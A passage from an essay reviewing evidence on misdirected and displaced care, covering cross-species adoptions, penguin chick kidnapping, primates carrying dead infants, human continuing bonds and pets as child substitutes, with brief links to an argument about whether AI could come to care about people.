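Carzon, Delfour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-genus adoptions in delphinids*, describe an adoption that demanded more of the adopter. At Rangiroa Atoll in French Polynesia, a bottlenose dolphin took on a second calf while already raising one that the researchers presumed was her own. The second calf had a short, blunt beak, and they identified it as probably a melon-headed whale, which is a kind of dolphin despite its name. It was about one month old when researchers first spotted it in 2014, according to Tennenhouse (2019). When Pamela Carzon first saw the three together in April 2015, the dolphin's own calf was seven months old, according to Akst, in *Bottlenose Dolphin Adopts Whale Calf of Another Species*.

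The mother nursed the adopted calf, which learned to behave like a bottlenose dolphin and joined in the community's social life. The two stayed together for more than three years. Bottlenose dolphins bear one calf at a time and look after it for up to six years, so ScienceAlert calls a second calf a massive constraint on both the mother and her own offspring.

Her own calf disappeared while the adoption continued, which looks like the adopted calf displacing her own. But wild calves die for many reasons, and without other first-time mothers at the same atoll to compare her with, nobody can say whether hers would have survived without a rival for milk. She also may not have preferred the adopted calf. In a passage that ZME Science quotes, Carzon and colleagues attribute the adoption partly to the mother's inexperience and personality, and partly to the calf's persistence in staying with her.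 A tolerant mother can end up feeding a persistent calf without having chosen it over her own.

The adopted calf's fate is unknown. Picher-Labrie (2019) quotes Carzon as saying that nobody saw it again after its release and raises the possibility that it died of its injuries.

### The howler infants of Jicarón

Hrdy classified females' treatment of other mothers' infants as care, abuse or indifference, and the distinction is useful for males too. On Jicarón, an uninhabited island off Panama, white-faced capuchins carried off at least eleven infant howler monkeys over 15 months. Goldsborough (2025), in *Cracking Capuchins*, found these cases in footage from cameras her team had set up to study the capuchins' use of stone tools. The cameras had been running since 2017 but recorded no such case until January 2022. A young male she named Joker then carried four infants within four months. Two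 more subadult males and two juvenile males later did the same, and sometimes passed an infant between them several times a day.

The infants were less than four weeks old, and the males kept them for up to nine days. Four died, probably of starvation or dehydration. The cameras did not record what happened to the other seven, but the researchers suspect that none survived.

Goldsborough first thought this was adoption. She came to doubt it because the carriers were male and adopters are nearly always female, as the Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers* explains. The males neither played with the infants nor ate them, but carried them on their backs or bellies during their usual activities. Adults called from nearby trees, some infants tried to escape, and the capuchins threatened the adult howlers, according to Science News Explores' *Young capuchins are kidnapping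 baby howler monkeys*.

Male capuchins can't produce milk, so their failure to feed the infant howlers doesn't by itself show that they didn't care. Stronger evidence is that they kept the infants from returning to their mothers, who were within earshot. A male at all sensitive to what an infant needed could easily have let it go back. Carrying is part of parental care in capuchins, but these males did it without the rest of that care. The researchers think the habit spread because the males copied one another, and suggest that boredom may have started it, as the island has no predators and few competitors for food.

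Females can behave in a similar way. *Heterospecific social behavior in primates* (Grueter, Roncin and colleagues, 2026) retells a case in which three spider monkeys took turns carrying an infant howler monkey that they may have stolen. They pulled at its limbs to get it from each other, and one rested on top of it for half an hour while it cried. The infant died soon afterwards.

These cases are relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that an AI might have a drive towards people that is more like curiosity than concern. A strong interest in keeping infants close can look like care, but on Jicarón at least four infants died as a result of it, though there was no sign of hostility towards them.

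### Penguins that have lost a chick

Whether an animal responds to a youngster also depends on the animal's own state. The clearest evidence comes from emperor penguins, which breed in dense colonies on Antarctic sea ice. Adults that have lost an egg or chick often try to take another bird's. The parent fights back but sometimes loses. Most kidnappers abandon the chick within hours, and cold or a predator then kills it.

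Angelier, Barbraud and colleagues (2006), in *Kidnapping of chicks in emperor penguins*, suspected that the kidnapping was due to prolactin, a hormone that promotes parental behaviour in birds and mammals. In most birds, prolactin falls soon after the eggs or chicks are gone, but in emperor penguins it stays high for weeks or months. After laying, a female spends about two months on a trip to feed at sea, and she has to return ready to care for a chick she has never seen. If her prolactin depended on seeing and hearing a chick, it would fall while she was away. Because it stays high without a chick, a penguin whose chick has died is still ready to look after one.

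To test this, the researchers caught 47 failed breeders. They injected 23 with bromocriptine, a drug that suppresses prolactin, and 24 with an inactive solution. They then watched the colony for three hours a day over the following week.

| | Bromocriptine | Inactive injection |
|---|---|---|
| Birds injected | 23 | 24 |
| Birds seen with a chick at least once | 7 (30.4%) | 13 (54.2%) |

The difference in these counts is in the expected direction, but in groups this small it could plausibly be due to chance. A statistical model that allows for birds the observers missed on a given day provides stronger evidence. In that model, a treated bird was about 4.5 times less likely than an untreated bird to become a kidnapper from one day to the next. The treated birds that still took chicks had started with more prolactin than the other treated birds. Angelier and colleagues suggest that kidnapping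 requires prolactin above some threshold, and that the drug did not bring these birds below it.

The experiment has some weak points. The team checked hormone levels after the injection in only two captive birds, one from each treatment. Prolactin fell from 22 to 6.6 nanograms per millilitre in eight days in the bird given bromocriptine, and from 24.1 to 20.5 in the other. Bromocriptine also acts on the brain's dopamine system and could have reduced kidnapping that way. A 2023 review, *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds*, describes prolactin as essential for incubation but not necessary once the eggs have hatched.

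Still, the experiment helps explain behaviour that otherwise seems to benefit nobody. Most kidnappers have already bred successfully, so they do not need the practice, and they don't appear to favour relatives. The care is also brief. Emperor penguins know their own chick by its voice and refuse to feed others, and Angelier and colleagues suggest that a kidnapper gives up because it does not recognise the chick's call. On this account, the hormone starts the care, which lasts only if the adult recognises the chick. A reed warbler has no comparable check on the chick in its nest, and it feeds a cuckoo for weeks.

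The penguin's own chick was already dead when the penguin began caring for the substitute, so the substitute did not draw the penguin away from its chick. This order of events matters for the argument about AI because care that shifts to something else after its original target is lost is misdirected but not displaced.

In some mammals, the young animal may help make the carer ready to care for it. *A wild Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin adopts a socially and genetically distant neonate* describes a calf near Mikura Island in Japan whose mother died. A female who was not yet fully adult and had no close social or family tie to the mother swam with the calf on all 18 days of observation over about four months. On three of those days the calf was in the suckling position, and observers saw milk leaking from the female. If she had never given birth, the calf's suckling may have caused her to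 start producing milk.

### What the reports leave out

One good record is enough to prove that animals can care for young of another genus, and the adoptions of the marmoset and the melon-headed whale each provide one. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a 2025 review of peaceful contact between groups, lists no other cross-genus adoptions. This doesn't show whether such adoptions are very rare or often go unobserved. A capuchin that finds a baby marmoset and ignores or eats it is unlikely to be the subject of a paper, and without a count of those encounters, we can't calculate how often they lead to adoption instead.

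Retelling distorts these cases further. In its account of Jicarón, the Max Planck Society says in passing that capuchins raised the marmoset into adulthood. But Izar and colleagues recorded that the marmoset disappeared when it was almost adult, and warned that they could draw "no strong conclusions" from the case.

In the most systematic attempt to collect such reports, Grueter and colleagues assembled 427 social interactions between primates and other species. Of these, 303 came from scientific publications, 58 from photographs and videos, and 66 from a survey sent to about 250 researchers, 37 of whom replied. Nearly two-thirds of the interactions were play or grooming, and most were brief. Adult females were more likely than adult males to be friendly rather than abusive.

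Grueter and colleagues predicted, based on Lorenz's baby schema, that adults would favour the young of other species, but they did not find this. Where the recipient's age was known, adults directed 44 friendly interactions at other adults and 37 at young animals. For adult females the figures were 25 and 9, a significant difference in the opposite direction from the prediction. Mothers may keep their young out of reach, and many of these contacts were grooming, which primates routinely give to adults, so the result is weak evidence about who would receive parental care. It does suggest that an infant's looks are not the main reason primates make friends outside their species. Grueter and colleagues warn that striking and human-like episodes are probably over-represented, and that the collection does not show how common such behaviour is.

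Researchers get better estimates when they follow a whole population. In *Adoption and feeding of fieldfare nestlings and fledglings by European blackbird*, Wysocki, Wawryniuk and colleagues (2023) report on long-term monitoring of blackbirds, which included one nest where blackbirds fed young fieldfares, a related thrush, and 12 cases where they fed young fieldfares that had left the nest.

King, Forsyth and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, followed 326 young kangaroos over six years and found that 11 (3.4 per cent) were adopted by another mother. The adopters were not close relatives, and adoption did not improve the young kangaroos' survival. Adoption was more common in years when many females had large young in the pouch, which would make it easier to mix them up. Four of the adoptions came from mothers swapping young, so each of those mothers still had one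 to care for. In three others, the adopter's own pouch young later disappeared. This is what would happen if the adopted young displaced them, but three cases are too few to tell whether adoption caused the loss.

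## Records of care that continues after death

Emperor penguins that lose a chick often try to take another, but many monkey and ape mothers carry their dead infants for days or weeks. These mothers are caring for their own offspring rather than a substitute, but the care can no longer help the infant. Whether it is a mistake depends on why the mother does it.

### Mummified infants at Bossou

In 1992 a chimpanzee called Jire, from a small community at Bossou in Guinea, lost her two-and-a-half-year-old infant to a respiratory illness. She carried the body for at least 27 days, groomed it, took it into her nest and showed distress whenever she was apart from it. In the dry season of 2003, a respiratory epidemic killed five of the community's 19 chimpanzees, including two infants. Jire carried the body of one, her infant Jimato, aged 1.2 years, for 68 days. Another mother, Vuavua, carried the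 body of the other, her first infant, Veve, aged 2.6 years, for 19 days.

The mothers groomed the bodies and chased flies away from them, twice with a tool. The bodies swelled, lost their hair and dried into mummies. By the time Jire left Jimato's body behind, carrying had destroyed much of the skull, and the face was unrecognisable. Almost nothing on Lorenz's list of infant features remained, and the bodies neither moved nor called. If cues kept Jire's care going for 68 days, they can't have been the ones that normally draw care to a living infant.

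### How often mothers carry, and for how long

*Why do some primate mothers carry their infant's corpse?* (Fernández-Fueyo, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2021) compiles 409 published cases of how mothers in 50 primate species responded to an infant's death. Mothers carried the body in about 80 per cent of the species, some for up to four months, according to Neuroscience News' *Primate Mothers May Carry Infants After Death as a Way of Grieving*. Great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia did so most often and for longest. Lemurs did not carry their dead, though some returned to the body or gave the calls that mothers and infants use to keep in touch. The researchers counted a failed attempt to lift the body as "not carried", according to *Compiled comparative data and the R code* (2021), so the result doesn't show that lemurs are less attached.

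Young mothers were more likely than old ones to carry their dead infants, and mothers were more likely to carry infants that had died from illness than from an accident or an attack. They carried younger infants for longer, with a sharp drop at about half the age of weaning. The effect of the infant's age on duration is the firmer result, because it appears in both the published paper and a draft that Fernández-Fueyo and colleagues posted six months earlier. In the draft, no combination of factors improved on a model without them in predicting whether a mother would carry.

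As with adoptions, long-term studies of single populations show what is typical better than collected case reports, which probably over-represent cases in which a dead infant was carried for a long time. *Why chimpanzees carry dead infants* (Lonsdorf, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) used decades of records from Gombe in Tanzania, and *Dead-infant carrying by chimpanzee mothers in the Budongo Forest* (Soldati, Fedurek and colleagues, 2022) did the same for two communities in Uganda. *Responses of mountain gorillas (Gorilla beringei beringei) to deceased infants* (Munyawera, Morrison and Eckardt, 2026) covered nearly 22 years of observations, and *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons* (Avilés de Diego, Dal Pesco and Fischer, 2026) covered about 11 years in Senegal.

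| Population | Infants that died | Carried | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gombe chimpanzees | 42 whose bodies observers saw | 33 | Median 1.8 days, longest 15.7 |
| Budongo chimpanzees | 53 that a mother might have carried | 12 | Nine for 1 to 3 days, the others for 18, 56 and 89 |
| Mountain gorillas | 141 | 60.5% | Average 4.9 days |
| Guinea baboons | 64 | 22 | Median 1 day, longest 5 |

The rates cannot be compared because observers at Budongo often did not see a mother until days after her infant had died. At Gombe, every mother known to have had access to her infant's body carried it. Carries there averaged a little over three days, compared with about 33 days in an earlier analysis of nine published chimpanzee cases. Communities may differ in this behavior, but Bossou is clearly an extreme.

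### What the mothers seem to recognise

The way chimpanzee mothers at Gombe carried dead infants suggests that they knew the infants were dead. They often changed how they carried an infant within a few hours of its death, holding it in the mouth or one hand, draping it round the neck or dragging it along the ground. A mother with a sick infant instead holds it against her belly with one hand and walks on her other three limbs. Some of the new postures would hurt a living infant, and they look more like the ways chimpanzees carry objects.

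Soldati and colleagues point out that a mother might simply be adjusting to an infant that can't hold on. Her change in behavior therefore shows that she can tell this body from a healthy infant, but not that she understands death as permanent.

Guinea baboons change their handling more gradually. Mothers at first carry the body carefully, then by one hand or in the mouth, and some finally drag it so that its head knocks against stones. In six of the 22 cases a baboon ate part of the body. One mother groomed her infant and carried it fairly carefully on the day she began to eat it. Avilés de Diego and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is "cue-driven, rather than concept-driven". On their account, cues associated with food replace infant cues as the body decays, and the mother needs no idea of death. Fur may be one of the cues that prompt grooming. Reiderman, Dezeure and Carter (2024),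 in *Wild Baboons Groom Objects with Fur*, proposed that this could help explain why animals other than the mother carry corpses.

This account fits the baboons better than it fits the longest chimpanzee carries. At Budongo, a mother called Ketie carried her dead two-year-old for 18 days, although the body had lost all its hair by the fourth day. Another mother, Upesi, carried the mummified bodies of two newborns, the first for at least 56 days and the second for at least 89. If mothers stop carrying when the infant's cues fade, these carries should have ended much sooner. Observers never saw either mother groom or inspect the bodies, though both waved flies away from them. A mother who thought her infant was alive would presumably have given it more care.

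Inexperience with death doesn't seem to explain why chimpanzee mothers carry dead infants, because it predicts that a mother would give up sooner the second time. Four Budongo mothers each carried two dead infants on separate occasions. Three carried the second for longer, and the fourth carried both for the same time. The later carry was also longer in six of nine comparable cases from other chimpanzee studies.

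The best evidence that mothers don't know their infants are dead is that they carry them less often after violent deaths, when wounds make the death more obvious. At Budongo, observers saw five mothers who were with a dead infant but not carrying it, and all five had lost the infant to infanticide. But mothers may also abandon killed infants because holding on to the body could provoke further attacks from males. An analysis of 83 chimpanzee and bonobo cases, not yet peer reviewed, suggests this (reported in Taub, 2026, *Bereaved Chimp Mothers Continue To Carry Their Dead Infants*). Ignorance may well explain the first hours of carrying in some cases, but it is a poor explanation for carrying that continues for weeks.

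### Hormones and the cost of carrying

Perhaps hormones keep the mother ready to care, as prolactin seems to in penguins, until she stops producing milk and her reproductive cycle returns. This would explain why, in the cross-species data, mothers carry younger infants for longer. It also fits the records from Budongo, where mothers carried 11 of the 25 infants that died in their first month and none of the 17 that died between one month and one year. Upesi stopped carrying her infant after 89 days, at about the time her cycle resumed.

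Other cases don't fit a hormonal explanation. Only two Gombe chimpanzees carried an infant's body for more than ten days. Both resumed cycling and mating while still carrying it, and one was not the infant's mother. Ketie's infant was two years old. Hormones may make carrying more likely, but they do not set how long it lasts. None of these studies of chimpanzees and baboons measured hormones.

Mothers may also keep carrying dead infants partly because another day or two does them little harm. The threshold formula for feeding a doubtful chick applies here too. If abandoning an infant that would have revived harms a mother 1,000 times as much as carrying a dead one for another day, she should keep carrying as long as the chance of revival is above about 0.1 per cent. That could justify a short carry after an illness, and a shorter one after an obviously fatal wound. No plausible numbers would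 justify carrying a mummy. But selection may have produced only a strong reluctance to leave one's infant behind, with little pressure to refine it because most carries last only a few days.

Carrying a dead infant hinders feeding and climbing and exposes the mother to predators. Guinea baboons walk 3.5 kilometres a day on average, which may be why they stop carrying their dead early. Nobody at Gombe saw a chimpanzee carry a dead infant older than three, perhaps because the body was too heavy. Weight could therefore explain part of the age effect that researchers attribute to hormones.

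### Attachment to one infant

The remaining explanation is that the mother is attached to this infant and does not want to part with it. When other females attacked Upesi, she dropped the body and left with the group, but soon came back for it. Some mothers give alarm calls if they lose the body or someone takes it, according to Live Science's *Why do primates carry around dead infants?*. Barbary macaque mothers in an outdoor enclosure were silent while they could carry their dead infants, and made long contact calls after the bodies were gone. Avilés de Diego and colleagues interpret this as distress at separation, not at death, which seems right and is what we would expect if the mothers were attached to their infants.

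Tests based on the strength of the bond have been less helpful, because researchers disagree about what to expect. Lonsdorf and colleagues took the hypothesis to predict that mothers would carry older infants for longer, because they had had more time to bond. Fernández-Fueyo and colleagues found that, across species, mothers carried younger infants for longer, and interpreted that as a sign of strong bonds too, because younger infants depend more on their mothers. Since the hypothesis has been used to explain both patterns, neither gives it much support. The analysis that Taub describes found that chimpanzees and bonobos carried older infants for longer, while in 22 cases at Gombe, the infant's age made no detectable difference to how long it was carried.

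Two observations suggest that attachment to the individual is not a full explanation. At Gombe, animals other than the mother were the main carriers in eight of the 33 cases, and they carried for about as long as mothers did. Three had adopted the infant before it died, but in the other five cases adults had taken the infant from a living mother and had had little time to bond with it. The second observation is that Upesi, a few days after observers last saw her with the first body, appeared with a twig about 50 centimetres long. Over the next week and a half they repeatedly saw her carrying one like it, moving it between her mouth, her hand and the crook of her leg, as she had the corpse. Soldati and colleagues cautiously suggest that the twig was a substitute, and know of no similar case in another primate. If they are right, her behaviour after the infant's death came partly from an urge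 to carry something.

An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by letting a mother choose between the bodies of her own infant and another of the same age. None of these studies ran this test, and few field researchers would want to.

The most famous case outside the primates is Tahlequah, an orca. Taub reports that she held on to the body of her newborn for 17 days in 2018, and did the same after losing a second calf in early 2025. As with Upesi, the repetition makes it less likely that she simply didn't know the calf was dead. But both records come from one whale, so they may reflect her temperament more than orcas in general. Whales and dolphins also lift weak companions to the surface to breathe, so a mother could begin by trying to save a calf and then fail to stop. We can't tell from Tahlequah's behaviour whether or when her reason for holding on changed.

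### People who keep a bond with the dead

Human mourners can say what they believe, which removes much of this uncertainty. They know the person is dead, but many go on caring. They visit graves, keep promises, and talk to a dead husband or daughter without expecting a reply.

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists regarded continued attachment to the dead as something to get over. In 1917 Sigmund Freud had described mourning as work that gradually withdraws attachment from the dead person and leaves the mourner free to attach to someone else. *Continuing Bonds*, a 1996 collection edited by Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman, challenged that view, arguing that bonds with the dead are a normal part of grief and change over time. Silverman and Nickman had studied children who had lost a parent, many of whom dreamed about the parent, talked to them and kept their belongings.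 Klass had worked with bereaved parents, who kept a place for the dead child in the life of the family.

Freud's own experience did not match his theory either. In 1929, nine years after his daughter Sophie died, he wrote to a colleague who had lost a son. He said that they would never find a substitute, and that even something that filled the gap completely would remain something else.

Later researchers tested whether continuing bonds help or harm the mourner. Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut reviewed the evidence in 2005 and found no general answer. People who miss someone most are likely both to seek closeness and to feel worse, so a correlation between bonds and distress doesn't show that the bond causes the distress. The kind of bond seems to matter. In 2010 Nigel Field and Charles Filanosky distinguished externalised bonds, such as briefly hearing the dead person's voice, from internalised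 ones, such as drawing on the person's example for guidance. Externalised bonds were more common after violent deaths and among mourners who felt responsible for the death. Internalised bonds were associated with reports of personal growth.

In the externalised kind, a sound or shape briefly triggers the old response, much as in cue-triggered care. The internalised kind depends on knowing who the person was and that they have died. Both lines of research provide little evidence on whether displacement occurs, because the studies mostly measure the mourner's own symptoms. A parent absorbed in a dead child might give less care to the living ones, but testing this would require tracking how those children fare.

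### Whether the dead can benefit

Care for the dead might still be misdirected if nothing can be good or bad for them. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. On this view, a daughter who finishes her dead father's book does nothing for him, because he no longer exists.

George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg replied in the 1980s that the beneficiary is the father as he was when alive. He wanted the book to appear and spent much of his life on it. When he died, it was still open whether he had worked in vain, and publication makes it true that he had not. This settles a fact about his life without causing anything to happen during it, so the present does not have to change the past.

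But getting what one wants isn't always a benefit. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and hoping that she recovers from an illness. If she recovers years later and he never hears of it, his wish has come true, but his life seems no better. Defenders of posthumous benefit usually answer that only wishes about one's own life and projects count, which would include the father's book and exclude the stranger's recovery. People who think that only a person's own experiences can make their life better will reject even this answer.

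I find the reply to Epicurus plausible, but the argument that mourners are mistaken fails even without it. The daughter has no false belief about who her father was or whether he is alive, and much of what mourners do, such as missing someone, isn't an attempt to benefit anybody. Feeling for a fictional character raises a harder problem, because there was never anyone with wishes to honour.

### Mistaken care and care for a particular individual

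Care can continue after its recipient dies because the carer does not realize the recipient is dead, or because the carer is attached to that particular individual. Mistaken care should stop once the carer learns of the death, and it should transfer readily to anything that supplies the same cues. Attachment to an individual can persist after the carer learns of the death, and even a closely matching substitute does not satisfy it. By these tests, the baboons' care seems mostly triggered by cues, the chimpanzees' prolonged carrying of dead infants remains ambiguous, and much human grief is clearly attachment to an individual.

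Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that someone who loves a person does not look to "trade up" to another who has more of the same good qualities. If love were simply a response to those qualities, refusing the exchange would make no sense. The second premise of the argument about AI treats care as this kind of response, one that shifts to whatever presents a better set of cues. Human grief is a clear exception, since a bereaved parent may love a new child as much as the one who died without regarding the new child as a replacement.

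This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because people form such attachments to only a few others, usually over years of contact, while the hope is that AI would care about billions of people it has never met. An AI attached to particular people would not want to replace them with Habryka's idealised humans, but that attachment would not protect anyone else.

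## Surveys and population data on pets as substitutes for children

Pet owners, like bereaved parents, are usually attached to one particular individual. But a pet belongs to another species, so by Hamilton's rule no benefit to the animal could offset what the owner gives up. About half of the world's households include an animal, according to *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping* (Herzog, 2014). No other substitute for children gets so much human care. Some governments register pets, so researchers can look for displacement across a whole population, not just in one nest or troop.

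### Pets as parasites, and the rival explanations

In *Reigning cats and dogs*, the psychologist John Archer (1997) concluded that pets are "the cuckoos in our nests". He divided lasting relationships between species into those that benefit both sides, those that benefit one side at no cost to the other, and those in which one side gains at the other's expense, which he called social parasitism. Dogs and cats have reproduced far more successfully than their wild ancestors. Archer found only minor benefits to owners' health and well-being, and he pointed out that the money, time and affection owners give their pets could have gone to children or relatives. He thought a small beetle that lives in ant colonies made a better comparison than the cuckoo. The beetle imitates the limited set of touch and smell signals that ants respond to, and the ants take it in and look after it.

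In Archer's account, Lorenz's baby features explain only what first attracts owners to a pet. *Why Do People Love Their Pets* (Archer, 1997) argues that owners go on getting satisfaction from a pet partly because they believe it has a human-like mind, and partly because it offers an unconditional relationship that other people seldom do. *Pet keeping* (Archer, 2011) adds that owners talk to pets as they talk to babies, which strengthens the bond.

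The weakest part of the theory is its claim that pets harm their owners. Archer expected this harm to matter mainly where resources are scarce, and he had no data showing that owners' children or relatives go without. If they don't, pets benefit without harming anyone, and by his own classification they aren't parasites.

Herzog reviews several other explanations. One is that pets may keep their owners healthy. A 1980 study found that heart attack patients with pets were more likely to survive the following year, but later findings conflict with this, and some studies found more depression and insomnia among owners. Another is that a pet may signal that its owner would make a good partner. In one experiment, a man asked 240 women in a shopping centre for their phone numbers. Ten per cent agreed when he was alone, and 30 per cent when he had a dog. Caring for an animal might also teach parenting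 skills, though Herzog found no direct support for this. An anthropologist writing in Scientific American suggests that people evolved to nurture in general, in which case looking after a dog would not be misdirected parental care.

Herzog thinks parental urges make pet-keeping possible, while culture largely determines whether and how people do it. He cites a comparison of 60 societies by Gray and Young. People lived with dogs in 53 of them but regarded them as pets in only 22. They fed dogs adequately and let them indoors in seven, and played with them in three. If infant features were enough to elicit parental care, far more of these societies should have pampered their dogs. However, *Pets in the Family* (2012) points out that pet-keeping is widespread among hunters and small-scale farmers, who have little to spare, so wealth doesn't explain it either.

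### What owners say their dogs are

In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 97 per cent of American pet owners called their pets part of the family, and 51 per cent said their pets were as much a part of it as a human member. In older surveys, the share who called their pets part of the family ranged from 48 to 87 per cent. In one by the American Veterinary Medical Association, 84 per cent of respondents called themselves their pet's mother or father.

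*Redefining Parenting and Family* (Gillet and Kubinyi, 2025) reviews research on dogs in child-like roles, mainly in Western societies. It reports that a growing number of owners regard their dogs as their children, and links this to falling birth rates and shrinking networks of relatives. But *Q&A about the child-like role of dogs in western societies* (2025), which answers questions about the review, denies that dogs are simply replacing children. It argues that large families and close communities used to give people connection and purpose, and that dogs now provide some of the connection and purpose that people have lost.

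A survey that makes owners choose a single role for their dogs can exaggerate how child-like dogs are to them. Gillet and her colleagues let owners choose several roles, including friend, child, colleague and security guard. According to Neuroscience News' *How Viewing Dogs as Family Changes Owner Behaviors*, they found three distinct types of owner, although they had recruited everyone from online groups for family dogs. Hogrefe's *From pets to family members* adds that a dog's role can change over its owner's life, and that some people raise dogs and children at the same time.

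Owners who call a dog their child seem to know how it differs from one. In Popular Science's *Dogs can fulfill our need to nurture*, Gillet says that many people find a dog less of a burden than a child, perhaps partly because they expect to outlive it. Someone who chooses a dog for that reason has not mistaken it for a child, whereas a warbler may mistake a cuckoo for its own chick.

### Falling births and rising pet numbers

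In 2022 Pope Francis complained that "dogs and cats take the place of children". This claim may mean that childless people keep more pets, that pets cause people to have fewer children, or that pets take money and concern away from people who already exist. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a couple who can't have children might get a dog, which would make pets more common among the childless without reducing births.

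National totals are often the only evidence offered that pets are replacing children. In Taiwan, annual registrations of new dogs and cats have overtaken births. The economist Ming-Jen Lin told The Star's *Trading cries for barks* (2026) that people joke that a stroller in Taipei's biggest park is more likely to hold a pet than a child. But any series that rises over twenty years will correlate negatively with any that falls. Suppose that out of 100 young households, 60 once had a baby and 10 a dog, and that now 40 have a baby and 30 a dog. These totals would be the same whether 20 households chose a dog instead of a baby, or all 30 dogs live with babies and rents or late marriage explain the fall in births.

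The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to families. Registrations in Taiwan jumped in late 2013, probably because the government made registration free for two months. Births fluctuated in 2010 and 2012, the years of the tiger and the dragon, because the zodiac influences when people there have children.

### Following the same people in Taiwan

*Cats, Dogs, and Babies*, a working paper by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), uses Taiwan's pet register, linked to tax records for 23 million people, to identify which households had pets. It follows these people from 2009 to 2020. Owners had registered about 71 per cent of dogs and 58 per cent of cats by 2023, so the register misses many animals.

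About 3.0 per cent of childless people had a dog on the register, compared with 5.6 per cent of parents. Much of this difference comes from the kind of people who have children. Once the economists adjusted for age, income, marriage and other circumstances, the gap fell to 0.9 percentage points. Childless people were slightly more likely to have a cat (1.6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent of parents), so the cliché about childless cat owners has some truth in it.

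After getting a dog, people became about 33 per cent more likely to have a child than people who got one later. The increase occurred only among people who had no children yet, while those who already had a child became modestly less likely to have another. Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that couples use a dog to practise for a baby.

They also say that these comparisons don't establish cause, since people choose when to get a dog. A couple who have just settled down may get a dog and then a baby because of the same decision, while those who get a dog later may not have settled down yet. The marriage records give this reading some support, because marriage rates among future dog owners started to diverge well before they got the dog. Either way, there is no sign in the data that a dog usually takes the place of a first child.

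To test for cause, the economists used the lump sums that Taiwan's local governments pay for each birth, often NT$10,000 to NT$30,000 (roughly US$340 to US$1,000). Counties introduced or raised these payments in different years, so the economists could compare early adopters with later ones. If dogs were a substitute for babies, making babies cheaper should have reduced the demand for dogs. Instead, the share of people getting a new dog each year rose by about 0.07 percentage points from 0.33 per cent, a 21 per cent increase. The effect had faded by the third year.

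From this Chen and colleagues estimate a cross-price elasticity of −1.32. It means that when children become 1 per cent cheaper, people acquire 1.32 per cent more dogs. Economists call two goods complements when this number is negative and substitutes when it is positive. To estimate the reverse effect, of cheaper dogs on births, they scale the figure by how much households spend on each. A dog takes about 3.2 per cent of a household's spending and a child about 20 per cent, so

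−1.32 × 0.032 / 0.20 ≈ −0.21.

A small correction for income barely changes the estimate, which implies that making dogs 10 per cent cheaper would increase births by about 2 per cent. In 2023, a would-be presidential candidate in Taiwan proposed giving expectant parents a cat or dog, but Chen and colleagues doubt that pets could solve low fertility.

This calculation needs caution. The payments raised births only slightly, and people who have just had a baby are less likely to get a dog, so it is unclear who got the extra dogs. Chen and colleagues suggest that some people were preparing for children, but something else may have changed in the same counties. The −0.21 is also derived from economic theory, not from observing births when dogs became cheaper. The evidence against pets reducing births is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they increase births is much weaker.

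The clearest displacement in these records is of dogs by children. After a birth, people were much less likely to get a new dog. The drop was smaller among people with higher incomes, which suggests that babies and dogs compete for time and money and that the baby usually takes priority. An earlier American study by Schwarz, Troyer and Walker (2007) likewise found that pets and children compete while the children are young but may go together once they are older.

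People also became more likely to get a dog after the death of a child, and more likely still after the death of a spouse. The response to a child's death resembles that of penguins that take a chick after losing their own. The result for the birth of a grandchild is unusable because Chen and colleagues report a modest rise in one passage and a sharp fall in another.

### Money and sympathy

The same paper puts the average cost of keeping a dog in Taiwan at NT$30,093 a year, about US$1,000. This limits how much money a dog can divert from people, but it does not show whether a household without a dog would spend the money on other people or on itself. Data on households' gifts to relatives and charities before and after they get a pet would help, but Chen and colleagues did not examine such data.

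In *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?*, Levin, Arluke and Irvine (2017) gave 256 American students an invented news report about the brutal beating of a one-year-old child, a thirty-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog. Each student read about one victim and rated feelings such as sympathy and tenderness on a seven-point scale, as described in Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*. The child received the most sympathy and the adult human the least, while the puppy and the older dog fell in between, with little difference between them.

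The students sympathized more with dogs than with people only when the human victim was an adult, though news outlets often report the result as showing that people care more about dogs than about people in general. Levin and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would matter more than species, and the students seem to have regarded even a grown dog as helpless. Their sympathy must have been concept-mediated, because they were reacting to a written description and not to a round face and big eyes. The experiment doesn't test displacement, because nobody had to choose between victims.

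### Saving a pet or a person

Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people to imagine that a bus was about to hit a pet and a person, and that they had time to save only one. The person was a foreign tourist at first, then someone with a progressively closer relationship to the participant. Everyone went through the series once with their own pet and once with somebody else's. People without a pet imagined having one.

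| Person in danger | Women saving own pet | Men saving own pet | Women saving another's pet | Men saving another's pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign tourist | 44.9% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Stranger from home town | 41.9% | 27.3% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Distant cousin | 27.3% | 15.3% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Best friend | 11.9% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Grandparent | 4.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Brother or sister | 4.6% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

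Overall, 40.2 per cent would save their own pet and let the tourist die, but 12.6 per cent would do so for someone else's pet. Another person's dog has the same sort of eyes and fur, so these cues can explain at most the smaller figure. The rest comes from attachment to a particular animal. Among those who explained why they chose their pet, about 60 per cent mentioned love or family. Another 27 per cent blamed the situation or said the tourist should have looked where he was going. Of those who saved the tourist, 92 per cent said that human life is worth more than animal life, a general principle that for them outweighed the attachment.

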